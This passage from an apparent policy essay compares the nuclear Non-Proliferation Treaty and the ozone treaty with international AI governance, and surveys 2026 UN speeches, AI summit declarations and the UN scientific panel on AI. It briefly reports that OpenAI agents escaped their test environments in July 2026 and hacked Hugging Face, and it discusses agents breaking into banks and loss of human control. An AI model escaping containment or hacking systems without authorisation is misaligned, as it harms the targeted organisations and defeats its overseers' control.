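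Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, gave the objection its best-known form after the tests of May 1998. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) asks why deterrence should not work for India if it keeps Western countries safe. He argues that the five nuclear-weapon states also protect their allies, so that a nuclear umbrella covers everyone from Vancouver to Vladivostok, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and leaves out only Africa and southern Asia. He calls these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid". The treaty's extension in 1995 made the division permanent, and China, he says, helped Pakistan's weapons programme without being punished. India would accept either disarmament or equal security for everyone, but the treaty offered neither.

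Talbott conceded that the monopoly of the five might look discriminatory from India. But he said in a speech that November that recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state would "break faith with the states that forswore a capability they could have acquired" and tempt others to seek the same status by testing weapons (Talbott (1998), in *U.S. Diplomacy in South Asia*). Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine had all given up nuclear weapons or the ambition to have them, so by his reasoning an exception for India would have been unfair to such states. This argument is a good reply to India's claim for recognition, but it does not justify the privilege of the five. To defend that privilege, Talbott could only point to the 18,000 weapons that the United States and Russia had dismantled or deactivated.

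Other critics doubt that discrimination was India's real motive. Weiss reports that the plutonium core for at least one of the 1998 tests dated from 1981, well before the extension that Singh says left India no choice. In June 1995 India even told the International Court of Justice that international law did not permit states to manufacture nuclear weapons. A writer in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that the nuclear threat to India had been falling before the tests and rejected the talk of apartheid as an excuse. I think these critics show that India had other reasons for testing, but not that its objection was insincere, since a government can resent an unequal rule and also want what the rule forbids. Singh's article ultimately asks for India to be treated as a member of the nuclear club, not for the club to be abolished.

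Pakistan refused to sign for a different reason. Its governments long offered to sign if India did, and Talbott describes its weapons programme as a response to India's. A later cut-off date that admitted only India as a nuclear-weapon state would have met India's complaint but made Pakistan's worse. A list of non-signatories does not show this difference.

Because India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it faced decades of restrictions on nuclear trade, which slowed its nuclear power programme. The United States then negotiated an agreement that let India buy nuclear fuel and technology while keeping its weapons, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rules. Talbott warned in an interview (Talbott and Gwertzman) that other countries would want similar exceptions. India got much of what it wanted by holding out, but few states are strategically important enough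 to do the same.

### Extra time and money for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol addressed ozone depletion, a problem that rich countries had largely caused. They had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 percent of its CFCs, the coolants and propellants that did much of the damage (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). A developing country could delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 300 grams of the controlled substances per person a year. The protocol also threatened trade restrictions against states that did not join, and it made few definite promises about money or technology.

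China and India refused to sign the Montreal Protocol. They used only a small share of the chemicals it restricted, but they had over a third of the world's population and their demand was growing fast. By one projection, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the protocol. The rich countries therefore had a strong reason to pay them to join.

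At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' incremental costs, meaning the extra cost of complying. They also strengthened the duty to transfer safer technology. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), seven developed and seven developing countries sat on the fund's first executive committee. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fund as a whole was set at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined.

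India's delegate told the meeting that the original text had discriminated against developing countries but that the amended one met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it for signature, and China's delegate said he would recommend ratification. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that the fund began operating on 1 January 1991. China joined the protocol that June, and India joined a year later.

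This sequence is good evidence that compensation mattered, and Pfluger concludes that it was the dominant factor. But the threat to trade also encouraged states to join. China wanted to keep exporting refrigerators and similar goods to countries in the treaty. India had less to gain, because two-thirds of its users were small or informal firms, and its officials feared "green imperialism" and dependence on chemicals that only foreign companies could make. In Pfluger's account, India joined for the aid and to avoid trade sanctions. Because the aid and the trade threat came together, we cannot tell from the accessions how much either would have achieved alone.

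Sharma (1995), in *The phase continues*, reported that India had hoped for about $2 billion in payments but had received just over $10 million. India complained but stayed in the agreement, so the money it had received does not fully explain why it stayed.

### Four possible causes of acceptance

India objected to both treaties, so comparing its two decisions controls for some of the differences between countries. The stakes still differed greatly, because replacing a coolant is much easier than giving up a weapon that a hostile neighbour already has.

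| Possible cause | NPT | Montreal Protocol | Developers' safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Help with nuclear energy and a promise to negotiate disarmament | Money for extra costs and access to technology | None for foreign states |
| Equal obligations in the end | No date for ending the privilege of the five | Zero CFCs for all, with a 2010 deadline for developing countries | Each company sets its own obligations |
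| Verification | International checks in non-nuclear-weapon states | National reports on production and trade, with a committee on non-compliance | Mostly the company's own tests, with some outside review |
| Visible shared harm | Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later tests | The ozone hole | Mostly forecasts and warning signs from tests |

Of the four, equal obligations in the end have more support from India's conduct than one might expect. In 1988 its prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, offered to give up the nuclear option if the nuclear powers promised to eliminate their arsenals by 2010, which is also the year by which developing countries had to stop using CFCs. So India was asking in the nuclear case for roughly what it later got in the ozone case, a date on which the inequality would end. (Talbott adds that Gandhi also secretly ordered preparations for making bomb components, so nobody can be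 sure India would have kept its side.)

The ozone hole did less to persuade China and India than its fame suggests, and it seems to have persuaded mainly the countries that ended up paying. A spokesman for China's environmental agency said that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that China would go on producing ozone-depleting chemicals because the call for modernisation was irresistible.

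Verification can attract some states and repel others. A state that gives up nuclear weapons because it fears its neighbours needs to know that they have given them up too. India, by contrast, turned down inspections of all its nuclear facilities because it wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, which the inspections would have closed off.

### What people in the AI debate borrow

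Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern inspections and the control of materials. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea the following month. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed guarding advanced chips much as governments guard fissile material, mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Mauricio Baker, who reviewed nuclear verification in 2023, was more cautious. He concluded that states could probably manage the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements, but only after substantial preparation.

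OpenAI's proposal borrowed the inspectors and left out Articles IV and VI, which were the reason many states agreed to inspections at all.

The ozone treaty serves more as encouragement. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, cites it in *The Coming Wave* (2023) as one case of states cooperating against a harmful technology. The example is fair, but it is much stronger evidence for a treaty with a fund than for a company's policy.

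### Where both comparisons break down

Governments own nuclear weapons, so they can make promises about them, but private companies own the leading AI models, as they owned the patents on CFC substitutes. In London in 1990, a developing country's delegate complained that rich countries passed laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology. Similarly, the US government can now stop a shipment of chips to Kenya fairly easily, but it could promise Kenya lasting access to a model only if Anthropic or OpenAI agreed or a law required them to provide it.

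AI also has no settled line between peaceful and dangerous use. The NPT separates reactors from bombs, though the same enrichment plant can serve both. Similarly, a single AI model may help one user find software flaws to fix them and another to exploit them. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because CFCs had substitutes and every state could aim to phase them out. States are not proposing to eliminate AI, so they would have to negotiate who may have how much of it and for what purposes.

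AI development is also harder to measure. Seismographs can detect a nuclear explosion and CFC production can be measured in tonnes, but whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Once someone has copied a model's weights, they can easily make more copies. Most verification proposals start with chips because they are easier to count, but a limit on chips goes out of date in the same way as a compute threshold.

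Unlike both treaties, the safety frameworks place no obligations on foreign states and offer them no benefits. The charge of apartheid therefore fits the American chip quotas of January 2025 much better than the frameworks. But NPT members at least had a text to invoke. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. Foreign governments have no such claim on a company's pledge, and the company can rewrite it.

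Most states also lack the leverage that China and India had over ozone, when either the agreement accommodated them or they could undo it by building more refrigerators. Kenya, for example, cannot undo an agreement on frontier AI by staying out of it, so the leading states have less reason to pay for its signature. Even in 1990, one major contributor insisted that the ozone fund should not become a precedent for other negotiations. Most states could gain leverage if dangerous capabilities become cheap enough for many more countries to build, but by then the leading states would be negotiating over models that others already had.

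## What governments say in speeches and statements

States with little bargaining power can still express their views in speeches. In September 2026, most of the leaders and ministers at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in New York talked about AI. The Security Council discussed it the same week, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as guests.

### 128 speeches out of 194

Closing the Assembly's debate, its chair, Bangladesh's foreign minister Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. There were 194 statements, by the figures in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), so about two in three speakers mentioned AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies,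 gave Goldberg a slightly higher count in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, saying that 135 countries had mentioned AI, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017.

The comparison with four years earlier makes the change look more sudden than it was, because that debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gill's figure for 2025 is a better baseline. By his figures, mentions nearly tripled in a year when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had begun to break into real computers. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models.

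Both men were counting mentions of AI. A speech with one hopeful sentence about AI tutors counts as much as a speech about losing control of AI. President Trump's speech counts the same, although he told the Assembly that the warnings were vastly overblown. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* describes Gill's 135 as leaders who "raised concerns", a stronger claim than the one Gill made to Goldberg. Neither total shows how many speakers objected to a rule, or whether any of them had a company's safety framework in mind.

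### Who spoke in the Security Council

The UN Security Council has five permanent members, which can veto its decisions, and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. France held the Council's monthly presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

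The United States and its allies have mostly decided when the UN Security Council discusses AI. Britain convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea planned the next for September 2025. At the end of that year, four European states (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and security, which Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses. Elected members can also pick topics. Albania and the United Arab Emirates chose AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation for an informal meeting they organised in December 2023.

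At the 2026 meeting, the companies asked for a larger government role. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and fast systems for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also suggested better evaluation systems and common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns*. These proposals would make parts of the companies'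 own frameworks international, especially the tests, but none would give Kenya or Vietnam a vote on the release of a particular model.

France and Britain largely agreed with the companies. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, and urged states to write rules together within the UN. Ed Miliband, his British counterpart, said that governments "cannot outsource to private companies" the duty to protect their people. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also records his promise to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". Britain would expect to help write them, and Miliband mentioned that its AI Security Institute works "hand in glove" with the United States and the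 leading laboratories.

The United States wanted no global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and said that international bodies should share good practice and help states build expertise at home. The day before, Trump had told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that America was well ahead of China and everyone else, and "we're going to keep it that way", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

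Trump's remark is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the instrument reading. He openly stated the aim that critics attribute to people who write AI rules, but he was arguing against rules. If the American government saw global safety standards as a good way to hold other countries back, it would probably propose them. It may believe that export controls and few rules at home protect its lead better. The companies' motives are a separate matter, since they were asking for standards that Trump had just rejected.

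Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should be neither "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" nor "mere recipients of standards and norms that they did not adequately participate in shaping". Many poorer states share this complaint.

Wagner was asking for a part in writing rules, which is compatible with wanting strict ones. France's proposal for joint drafting at the UN would go some way towards meeting her. Britain's single set of principles would meet her only if Congo sat at the drafting table from the start. Under the American position there would be no global text for anyone to draft, and Congo would go on living with whatever the companies and the US government decided for themselves. (She did not say whose norms she had in mind. Her words fit the European Union's AI Act and the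 OECD principles at least as well as the thresholds in Anthropic's policy.)

Liberia, another elected member, was more worried about delay. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said the Council could not wait for a total collapse before organising collective defences, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He warned against regulating too much as well as too little.

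### Four kinds of objection

Wagner's complaint about drafting was the most common one among the smaller states. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, told the Assembly that badly governed AI could leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere". In November, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to comment on the rules that affect them. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same summit that 111 of the countries at a UN dialogue on AI in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. allAfrica (2026) carries the UN news service's report on the summit.

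Guterres's figure is hard to accept literally, because UNESCO's members negotiated an AI recommendation in 2021 and the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions in 2024. It makes more sense if it refers only to talks outside the UN. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent non-UN initiatives on AI.

Other speakers objected mainly to unequal access to AI and to the means of building it. Angola's UN ambassador, Francisco José da Cruz, connected this with the complaint about drafting. He argues that gaps in technology keep developing countries from taking a full part in governing AI as well as in developing it (allAfrica's *Angola*). On this view, a delegation gains little from joining negotiations if it has no engineers to advise it. Chola Milambo of Zambia made a similar point in May 2026, calling for investment in local engineers,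 technicians and institutions so that countries could shape how they use AI and not simply receive it (iAfrica's *Zambia and China Push for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Forum*). Gill, citing the World Bank's development report, says that rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

Ahmed Attaf, the Algerian foreign minister, put some of the blame on African states themselves. He told the Council in September 2025 that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations, and that this reflected the weakness of African states' legal frameworks (WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*). Ministers seldom volunteer criticism of their own side, which makes it more credible than a complaint about someone else.

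Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the Council an example of unequal access that bears directly on safety frameworks. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, it relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Filters that stop criminals from asking about software flaws can also stop their victims from getting help. Hugging Face had the staff to switch models during the attack, but a ministry in a low-income country may not. Delangue had a reason to tell this story because his business is built on open-source models, but the safeguards do have this drawback.

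Some speakers implied that the leading states and companies put the wrong risks first. Briceño listed inequality, exposed critical systems and lost jobs. Guterres pointed to a paper by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. Safety researchers could accept that criticism without abandoning their own concerns, since a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English may help in a language its developer never tested. Gill told Goldberg that the risks from frontier laboratories were important but that dangers also arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions.

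None of these speakers called the frontier risks imaginary, but they wanted other risks added to the list. Trump was the one who dismissed those risks, and he leads the country where most frontier companies are based. The speeches of 2026 give little support to the idea that rich states worry about rogue AI while poor states dismiss it.

China objected to limits on development. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every state has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He condemned exclusive "small circles" that force countries to pick sides, and said that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. In another Council debate that autumn, he warned against technological barriers and an overly broad idea of national security, as El Balad's *الصين* reports. He seems to have been objecting to American export controls and alliances rather than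 to companies' safety frameworks, which do not govern whose technology other countries buy.

Smaller states sometimes use this language, but they rarely argue the point themselves. Congo and Belize did not mention a limit on how capable their models may become. This is roughly what we would expect if the ladder argument were right, because a state close to the frontier has more to lose from such a limit. However, China is also the main target of American chip controls, so it would have reason to complain even if the argument were wrong.

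### Which critics also fear losing control

Speakers who complained about the rules, or about who writes them, also described dangers from AI.

| Speaker | Complaint or condition | On the danger |
|---|---|---|
| DR Congo, in The Straits Times | Developing countries receive norms they did not help to shape | New technology may repeat old economic imbalances |
| Belize, in The Straits Times | Dependence on foreign technologies and rules | Badly governed AI can expose critical systems |
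| Somalia (2025), in allAfrica's *Somalia* | Access to AI should be fair | AI brings serious risks that need collective attention |
| Barbados, in allAfrica | Small states lack a say | Developers should pay if their agents hack a local bank |
| China, in Hürriyet Daily News (2026) | Great powers exclude others | China and the United States must keep AI under human control |
| Russia, in 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* | Talks must be inclusive and rest on consensus | Reducing risk begins with human control over AI |

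Among the critics, China and Russia spoke most directly about human control. (The Chinese entry comes from Xi Jinping's meeting with Trump on 24 September.) The smaller states mostly described concrete harms, such as a hacked bank or a failing network. This may be a difference of vocabulary, since an agent that breaks into a bank without instructions has escaped someone's control. Even so, the evidence that small states share the frontier companies' fear of losing control of AI is weaker than a count of 128 mentions suggests.

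Governments that accepted the danger did not necessarily support a global rule. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on its own controls, which in practice is close to the American position, although he and Kratsios publicly gave opposite assessments of the risk.

Somalia's President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud called for international regulation and warned the Council of "digital colonialism" in September 2025, ten months before the attack on Hugging Face. African leaders were therefore already expressing fear of both AI and dependence before the incidents of 2026, which may have made these concerns more urgent and led more speakers to raise them.

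### Several audiences at once

A speech commits a government to almost nothing, and most speeches have more than one audience. Milambo made his remarks at an event that Zambia organised with China, and the two countries jointly chair a UN group on building AI capacity. ECNS's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* (2026) reports that over two years the group has brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states for meetings and for workshops in China. A Zambian diplomat in that setting has a reason to stress exclusion and little reason to give his opinion of Chinese rules. Da Cruz, who also asked for AI governance free of politicisation, spoke at a briefing on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which China hosts every year. Both men may have been sincere, but nobody can cleanly separate Angola's or Zambia's own view from what suited the hosts.

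China's own statements vary with the outlet. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), a Hong Kong report based on the state broadcaster, reports Fu Cong telling the Council that the small circles serve certain great powers' attempts to monopolise technology and seek "digital hegemony". 新华网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), from the state news agency, omits the clause about hegemony but gives the rest of the passage almost word for word. The editors may have been short of space, or they may well have wanted a milder text that day because Xi was about to meet Trump at the White House.

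The United Arab Emirates used the Bridgetown summit partly to promote its own AI models. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Al Kaabi, a UAE minister, spoke about languages and heritage and then presented the Falcon models built in her country, including one for the Emirati dialect. A researcher coding speeches for "support for AI safety" would probably count this one, though much of it was about Emirati achievements.

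The phrase "AI governance" is also hard to interpret, because speakers use it for school curricula, export controls, UN panels and the release of frontier models. A minister who calls for inclusive AI governance has not said whether OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is in the right place. Demands are more informative when they specify who must do what.

### What Barbados asked for

In Bridgetown on 23 November, an interviewer asked Mottley whether a frontier laboratory should compensate Barbados when its agent breaks into a local bank, and whether the country needed a "kill switch" to shut off the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and argued that the power to say "that's it. No more" had to be a condition of the sale.

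Both demands concern the company directly, and no current safety framework would satisfy them. The switch could stop Barbados's own use of a model, but not an agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from a server in Texas. The demand for payment would cover such an attack, but to enforce it Barbados would need a court that the company obeyed. The demands are also unusual because officials elsewhere worry that an American company or the US government could cut them off, whereas Mottley wanted the power to shut off a model herself.

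She also warned that inequality would grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stayed in a few wealthy regions, and called for countries to develop AI locally to protect their sovereignty (TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*). She evidently saw no conflict between local development and tighter rules for frontier companies.

The summit's hosts, Barbados and the UN, closed it by calling on states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risk. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could carry these out. Much of this resembles what Amodei and Altman had asked for two months earlier. The main addition is help for poorer countries, and Guterres has proposed a fund for building AI capacity with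 initial pledges of about $3 billion.

This is modest evidence for the universal reading. A small state that helped write the text kept the testing of frontier models and also asked for outside evaluators. Mottley is unlikely to have called for more such tests if she saw them mainly as a way to protect American companies. The addition also fits the precedent of the ozone treaty, where India's objections eased once the text included funding. But the UN secretariat, which had its own views, co-wrote the text, and no states negotiated the wording. Gill had also said beforehand that the aim was to make national approaches more compatible "without imposing a single model", which is a looser goal than Miliband's single set of principles and easier for a wary government to accept.

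In a video message to the summit, President Macron argued for a stronger measure, under which companies would have to agree to the principles of a French-led call on AI security before gaining access to markets. France can make that threat because it belongs to the European Union's market of some 450 million people, while Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has much less leverage.

The hosts' declaration names no donors for the fund, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of a commitment from the United States or China.

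## Which states sign and vote for general AI principles

The Bridgetown declaration's hosts issued it in their own name, so no government had to sign it. Most other international AI principles come with a list of supporters or a record of a vote, and these show very broad support. At least 86 states endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration in February 2026, and no state opposed the UN General Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024.

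The number of signatures depends a great deal on which states had the chance to sign. Britain invited only about thirty governments to its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, so the 28 signatures were close to the maximum.

| Text | Led by | Supporters | Notable absences | What supporters agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles, 2019 | OECD members | 42 states at adoption | China, India, all of Africa | Promote trustworthy AI through national policy |
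| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | An expert group, then member states | UNESCO's 193 members | United States, then outside UNESCO | Assess the ethical effects of AI and rule out social scoring |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Britain | 28 states and the EU | Russia and most developing states | Identify shared risks from frontier AI |
| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | No objections, over 120 co-sponsors | None | Promote safe AI and help developing countries use it |
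| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | 27 states and the EU | China, Brazil | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risk |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | No objections, over 140 sponsors | None | Help developing countries build AI capacity |
| Paris statement, 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | 58 states | United States, Britain | Narrow digital divides and make AI open and sustainable |
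| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | India | 86 states at first | Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria, Türkiye | Widen access to AI through voluntary programmes |

The OECD describes its principles as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its 36 members at the time adopted them together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. China and India did not take part, but a month later they accepted the same principles at the G20, where both are members. The G20 leaders hardly changed the wording, so the forum probably mattered more to China and India than the content did.

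### From catastrophic harm to shared benefits

The governments at Bletchley warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but expressed equally strong hopes that it would bring prosperity (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). So far, states have come closest to drafting a safety framework of their own in Seoul, where ministers from 27 states met six months after Bletchley. They agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, for instance by helping someone make a chemical weapon or by evading human oversight, and they wanted proposals ready for the next summit in Paris.

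Later summit texts left out the thresholds. In February 2025 the Paris signatories focused on access, openness, jobs and the environment. The New Delhi declaration a year later does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "governance" or "human rights", all part of the earlier summits' vocabulary, but uses "voluntary" ten times. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and took note of a charter for spreading access to basic AI resources.

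*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) calls this a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. Developing countries and the United States both pushed in this direction. New Delhi was the first of these summits in the Global South, and many developing countries had asked for access to AI. The US administration that took office in January 2025 wanted less talk of safety. The wording doesn't show which side had more influence.

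Developing countries also got little from the summit. "Taking note" of a charter is about the weakest response diplomats can give it. Fortune (2026) reports that many people had hoped the summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, and that some who had hoped for a real change in governance left with mixed feelings.

Support for the New Delhi Declaration has kept growing. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala a few days later. According to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, about 118 countries took part in the summit, so around thirty did not endorse the text. Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list, although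 both had signed at Bletchley. Pakistan is also missing, but its rivalry with India is enough to explain that, whatever its views on AI.

### Why the United States refused Paris and joined New Delhi

In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and the United States did not sign the summit statement. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi text. The economist Nawar argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that American policy had not changed. In his view, Washington accepts voluntary coordination but refuses anything that might lead to supranational limits, which it thought the Paris statement might do.

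His account fits what the United States did that month. On 12 February 2026 it voted against a new UN panel of AI scientists, and nine days later India announced that the United States had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. However, the Paris statement was not binding either, so the United States must have feared what the text could lead to.

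The wording may also have mattered. The governments in Paris called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the Trump administration was opposing both ideas at home. Neither word appears in the New Delhi declaration, whose drafters wrote about access and energy efficiency instead.

If India softened the declaration to win US support, it seems to have done so before 10 February 2026. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU delegations that day, is almost identical to the final version, including the passages on voluntary measures.

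Britain's change of position is harder to explain. It had found the Paris statement too weak, yet it signed the New Delhi declaration, which is even weaker and contains nothing on global governance. Perhaps the British government did not want to take a different position from the United States either time, though it has not said so.

### Two UN resolutions that nobody opposed

The American resolution of March 2024 concerns safe, secure and trustworthy AI for non-military use. Fifty-five states, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa, sponsored the draft published on 11 March (UN, 2024). More than 120 other states had backed it by the time the Assembly adopted it ten days later, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

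In the resolution's opening paragraph, the Assembly resolves to bridge the digital divides between and within countries. The longest list of requests for states to help others covers money, infrastructure, training and technology for developing countries. In later passages, which come closest to a company's safety framework, the Assembly encourages states to have AI systems tested for risks before deployment and calls on them to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The United States probably needed the development passages to get the resolution adopted without a vote.

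China's resolution on capacity-building followed on 1 July. According to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024), it aims to raise developing countries' technological capabilities. More than 140 states sponsored it, and China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role" (Fortune, 2024). Morning Star reports that China had co-sponsored the American resolution.

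Both resolutions provide for transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can decline. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* shows this wording for the Chinese one. Neither resolution set up anything like the ozone treaty's fund.

Supporting each other's resolutions did not bring US and Chinese policies closer. While thanking the Americans, Fu attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

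### The UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who review the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where every government can discuss policy.

Negotiators had to settle who would choose the panel's scientists. Under the draft that the UN (2025) circulated that June, the secretary-general invites applications, considers nominations from governments and others, and submits a closed list of forty names. The Assembly appoints or rejects the whole list, so no government can strike out an individual scientist. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said that the EU had always prioritized the panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 (the UN's main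 bloc of developing countries) and China, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its core demands of capacity-building and meaningful participation, according to the UN's record. The group did not explain what it had conceded.

The United States did not block the consensus but objected six months later, when the forty nominees came up for appointment. It asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN (2026), 117 states voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote.

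The American representative said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Trump made the same argument in his speech that September. The representative's objection seems out of proportion to the panel's powers. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined even to recommend policies in its first report because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

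Ukraine abstained only because it objected to an expert whom Russia had nominated and who, Ukraine's delegate said, managed a leading Russian state bank. The delegate supported the panel itself, so treating the abstention as a lack of support for AI governance would misclassify Ukraine.

Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes that choice as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations. The co-chairs stressed that developing countries need the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI, not only access to it.

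Before the meeting, the UN received over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is better evidence of priorities than a signature, because respondents had to choose. Governments that put capacity first may still consider safety important, since a ministry without engineers may well think it needs capacity before it can act on safety. The governments that wrote in may also have different priorities from those that didn't.

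Some of the experts whom the Brookings Institution convened after Geneva saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and growth. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

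### China's organization and the BRICS statement

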